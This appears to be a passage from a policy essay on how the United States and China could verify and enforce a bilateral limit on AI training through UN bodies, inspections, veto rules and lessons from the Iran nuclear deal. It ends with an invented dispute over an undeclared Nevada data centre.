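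A government that fails to register an agreement can't invoke it before any UN body. *Obligation to Register Treaties and International Agreements with the United Nations* calls this a "milder sanction" for what is arguably a breach of the Charter. This sanction would matter most for secret annexes. Suppose the two governments published a limit on training but kept their rules for military sites secret. If China later accused the United States of breaking those rules, it could not rely on them in the Security Council or the International Court of Justice.

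The General Assembly could endorse the arrangement by a majority vote, or by two-thirds if it treated the matter as one of peace and security. The endorsement would show wide support but would not bind any country. A binding decision by the Security Council needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members.

Technical services would require less of both governments. For example, a UN body in Geneva could provide meeting rooms and keep a set of test questions that neither country had seen. It could also hold a digital fingerprint of each entry on each country's list of data centres. The fingerprint would reveal nothing by itself, but a government that later had to show it had declared a site could produce the original entry, and the UN body could confirm that the two matched.

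The two governments might go further and deposit the full lists in encrypted form. If opening a file took three keys, one for each government and one for the host, either government could keep it shut forever. If any two keys were enough, the host and the accuser could open it without the accused. The two-key rule would be more useful in a dispute, but it would be harder to get either country to agree to it.

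An inspecting agency would see far more. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, which they could renew once or cut short. The body would pass everything it learned to both governments, so an American company's training code would be held by an organisation that reports to Beijing. A UN agency modelled on the IAEA could keep such material from both governments and reach its own conclusions alongside theirs, as the IAEA does in Brazil and Argentina.

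### Who can stop an inspection

Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. The draft borrows its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The two countries could adopt the same principle by requiring consensus to stop an inspection rather than to start one. Every request would then succeed, because the country that made it would not vote to stop its own inspection. To prevent harassment, they could keep the draft's limit of 20 such inspections a year in each country. This change is an illustration, and its drawback for both governments is that neither could protect a secret site by voting.

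Disagreement over inspectors could also block an inspection, because the draft requires both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve them. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but this would help only if the governments finished the lists before the first dispute.

### When the accused has a veto

If an agency found that the United States had broken the treaty and reported it to the Security Council, the United States could veto sanctions on itself. China could do the same if it were accused. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but members have rarely applied that rule, and it doesn't cover sanctions or the use of force.

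Either country could veto a Security Council resolution to enforce a court ruling against it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days. An accused power would therefore have to defend itself in public, but the Assembly could only recommend a response.

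A permanent member can also use its veto to remove the people who watch for violations. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel meant to monitor sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it. The sanctions stayed in force, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved the members Guterres proposed a year earlier. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea.

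An AI agency that needed the Council's permission every year could end the same way. To prevent that, its founding treaty would have to give it a permanent mandate and its own money. Even then, the United States and China could cut off its funding if they were the only ones paying.

### The Iran nuclear deal as a test

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tested several guarantees at once. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium, and in return the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China were also parties to the deal. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which set out "a rigorous monitoring mechanism", according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

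IAEA inspectors could enter Iran's main enrichment plant every day, and instruments there measured enrichment continuously. The deal also had a procedure for suspicious sites elsewhere. Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to settle the matter. An eight-member commission then had seven days to decide, by five votes if its members could not agree, and Iran had three more days to comply. The United States, the three European countries and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China, so a refusal could last 24 days at most before it became a clear breach.

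Some of the guarantees were physical. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and put roughly 13,000 centrifuges into storage at home under IAEA seal. When the deal broke down, Iran could not retrieve the uranium from Russia, but it could use the stored centrifuges again.

The American promise to lift sanctions was the first guarantee to fail. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its limits. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it required no notice of withdrawal. Neither the inspectors' findings nor the Security Council's endorsement kept the United States in. Iran could penalize the United States only by exceeding its own limits, which it began to do in 2019.

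The penalties against Iran worked more as their designers intended. Resolution 2231 contained a "snapback", which reversed the usual effect of the veto:

1. A party to the deal tells the Security Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

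Neither Russia nor China could veto the return of old sanctions on Iran, though either could veto new ones. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring the old sanctions on 28 August 2025. According to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025), they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China also tried and failed to gain six more months, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

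Even an automatic penalty depends on other governments accepting that it has taken effect. Iran argued that the three European countries had effectively left the deal and so lost the right to complain, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Iran also pointed out that the UN Secretariat had declined to restore sanctions in 2020, when the Trump administration tried to trigger the same procedure after leaving the deal. Russia holds that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has nothing left to enforce, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

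Restoring the sanctions did not restore inspections. Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 9 September it agreed with the IAEA on a way to restart cooperation, but it said it would suspend that arrangement when the sanctions returned. The war was the larger cause of the break in cooperation, and snapback helped end an early attempt to restore it.

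Hopes for inspections rose again in June 2026, after a 14-point memorandum to end the latest war. The IAEA's chief said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but by November they had not resumed at the bombed sites. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran's nuclear chief has ruled out visits to sites under threat or attack unless the agency condemns the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026).

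A gap like that would be at least as damaging for AI. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 100,000 chips left unwatched for 17 months could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations:

4 × 10¹⁹ × 517 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷

Inspectors who returned later could count the chips, but they could reconstruct what the chips had done only if the operator had kept honest records.

### Why two permanent members could not copy it

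The commission that could order Iran to admit inspectors worked because a majority of its members were on one side. A council made up of only the United States and China would have no such majority. Adding other countries would create one, but Beijing would probably object to American allies holding the deciding votes, and Washington would object to a body in which China could win a vote.

In theory, a snapback provision could cover two permanent members of the Security Council. Both would vote in advance for a resolution under which a letter from either would bring UN sanctions on the other after 30 days. Each could then veto any attempt to stop the sanctions it had triggered. Either president could therefore use the sanctions in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, even if the other country was complying with the AI arrangement. There are also no old UN sanctions on either country to restore,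 and many governments would ignore new ones because they depend on trade with both.

The Iran deal was also lopsided, because it automatically penalized Iran for breaking its promises but not the United States for withdrawing its benefits. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept Iran's position, so their agreement would need penalties for both kinds of failure.

### Guarantees outside the Security Council

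The two countries could limit what each stands to lose by exchanging benefits in small steps. Suppose Washington agrees to license 100,000 advanced chips and Beijing agrees to open ten data centres to inspection. If Washington licensed all the chips first, it could end up with no inspections in return. If it licensed 10,000 after each data centre opened, neither side would ever be more than one step ahead. The arrangement would be weakest after the last step, when neither side has anything left to withhold. Annual renewal of the licences and inspections would avoid this, but it would also give each government a yearly chance to withdraw.

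MIRI's staged plan would build trust more slowly. Each government would first send the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential AI systems, listing their purpose, hardware and data centre locations, but not their weights. It would also announce large training runs beforehand. The two countries would then test ways of checking how chips are used, and adopt binding limits only at the end. MIRI describes the plan as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

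Withdrawal clauses give the other side time to respond before a country leaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and MIRI's draft requires 12 months. Under the draft, the departing country would have to use those months to transfer its large groups of chips to a place the Council approved, or destroy them. It is hard to believe that a great power that had decided to leave would do either. The notice period would still be useful if inspectors stayed. Without them, the departing country could complete the 290-day run in the earlier example well within the year, and the other side would know only that it was losing.

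Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of their draft. Each country could install a switch that lets the other permanently shut down its chips. All new chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working. Or the two powers could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize the equipment if either power left the agreement.

The switch looks like the most dangerous of these. In a crisis, each government would fear that the other was about to turn off its AI systems, which would give it a reason to act first. A thief who stole the codes could also shut the systems down. Baker and colleagues suggest that any tool able to enforce an agreement as well as verify it should need approval from several parties. That would make a sudden shutdown less likely, but if the accused country were one of those parties, it would again have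 a veto.

Chips in a third country would be safer from a sudden order. The Iranian case also supports this option, since the uranium in Russia was a better guarantee than the centrifuges stored in Iran. But the chips' owner would have to trust the host country, which the other power might pressure.

An assured supply could protect a country that gives something up. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan so that a state cut off for political reasons can still fuel a reactor without enriching its own uranium. As an illustration, a similar reserve for AI might hold American-designed chips for China and Chinese rare earths for the United States. Unlike minerals, stored chips lose value as faster ones are released. If a new generation arrived every two years and was 2.5 times as fast, 10,000 stored chips would do the work of 4,000 new ones after two years and 1,600 after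 four. The reserve would have to keep replacing its chips or hold a cash deposit instead.

### An undeclared data centre, from photograph to refusal

The following dispute is invented. It uses the deadlines in MIRI's draft, the illustrative rule that only consensus can stop an inspection, and the earlier limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run.

Suppose a Chinese satellite photographs a building in the Nevada desert that the United States has not declared, with a new substation and enough cooling for 40 megawatts. Forty megawatts is enough for the 100-day secret run in the earlier example. If a run has already begun, each day completes another 1% of it.

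| Step | The two governments alone | With a UN host |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0: query | China sends the photograph to Washington | China also gives it to the host, which records the time |
| By day 2: acknowledgement | Washington confirms that it has received the query | The same |
| By day 5: reply | Washington says that the building is a military logistics centre without AI chips | The host adds that Washington can produce no entry matching a fingerprint on file |
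| Day 6: inspection request | China asks to send its own inspectors | The host offers a team from countries that both sides have approved |
| Day 7: refusal | Washington cites national security, and each side publishes its own account | The host tells all members that Washington refused, and gives its own reading of the photograph |

A refusal on these grounds would not be unusual. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to deny an inspection that might threaten national security.

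The host could not force its way in either, but its offer would make the refusal more informative. Suppose Chinese officials think at first that there is a 30% chance of a banned run. They expect a cheating government to refuse any inspection 95% of the time. An honest government might refuse Chinese inspectors at a military site 80% of the time to protect other secrets. After a refusal, the chance of a violation rises only to about 34%:

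(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34

If an honest government would refuse a neutral team only 30% of the time, because the team would look for AI chips and nothing else, the same refusal raises the chance to about 58%:

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.58

How much a UN host would help depends on how much Washington trusts the team. If American officials believed its members would report to Beijing, they would refuse just as often and the host would add little.

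China would then have several lawful responses. It could treat the refusal as a serious breach and suspend its own duties, for example by closing its data centres to American inspectors. It could take proportionate, reversible countermeasures, such as withholding rare earths it had promised to supply. It could also give notice of withdrawal, or take the matter to the Security Council, where it would face an American veto.

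The United States would have lawful choices too. It could let inspectors in after covering sensitive equipment and removing documents, or allow them to measure only the building's electricity use. It could declare the site late and accept regular checks. If it thought China's countermeasures were excessive, it could object and respond in kind. It could also give notice of withdrawal itself.

Bombing or sabotaging the building would be much harder to justify. MIRI's draft would allow such "Protective Actions" as a last resort when there was credible evidence of work on superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to treat them as aggression. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence. But the United Nations Charter recognises that right in response to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one. Under Article 103, Charter duties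 prevail over duties under any other treaty, so two countries could not make an unlawful attack lawful by agreeing to it. An attack on a country that had never joined would be even harder to justify.

A host would give other governments a dated record and a neutral reading of the photograph. Otherwise they would hear two incompatible accounts and probably believe their ally's. With that evidence, the Netherlands or South Korea might delay shipments of chipmaking machines or memory until inspectors got in. No permanent member could veto those delays, because each exporting country would be deciding for itself.

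### What other governments would want in return

Governments asked to act on a host's findings would want some say in the rules. Under MIRI's draft treaty, all members could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, but the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves and would not have to adopt any recommendation. Selected members could join the Council's debates, without a vote. The two powers would pay the whole budget, which would save other countries money but also deprive them of influence.

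Supervised access to chips would be the main reason for other countries to join. For a country with few chips of its own, that might be better than today's export controls, which Washington can change alone. The offer might also look like an ultimatum from the two largest AI powers.

The Security Council could make AI rules agreed between the United States and China binding on every country. In 2004, it ordered all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, although most of them had no seat on the Council. If the United States and China won over the other three permanent members and found four more votes, they could impose their AI rules in the same way. Other governments would therefore have a reason to prefer endorsement by the General Assembly, where each could vote.

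The scientists' Venice statement, reproduced by Gardels, would spread the duties more evenly. Its international body would have all states adopt the same minimum measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires that trigger stricter checks. Other safeguards are possible. For example, the limits could lapse after five years unless a majority of members renewed them, or members could be guaranteed a share of each year's chips. A wider membership would make it harder for either power to block an inspection, but would also slow decisions and put more countries' inspectors near American and Chinese secrets.

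Countries in the chip supply chain could bargain for a seat on the Council as well as a guaranteed share. MIRI's researchers expect the Council to grow to include states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, where ASML is based, could ask for a seat before agreeing to enforce limits set by others.
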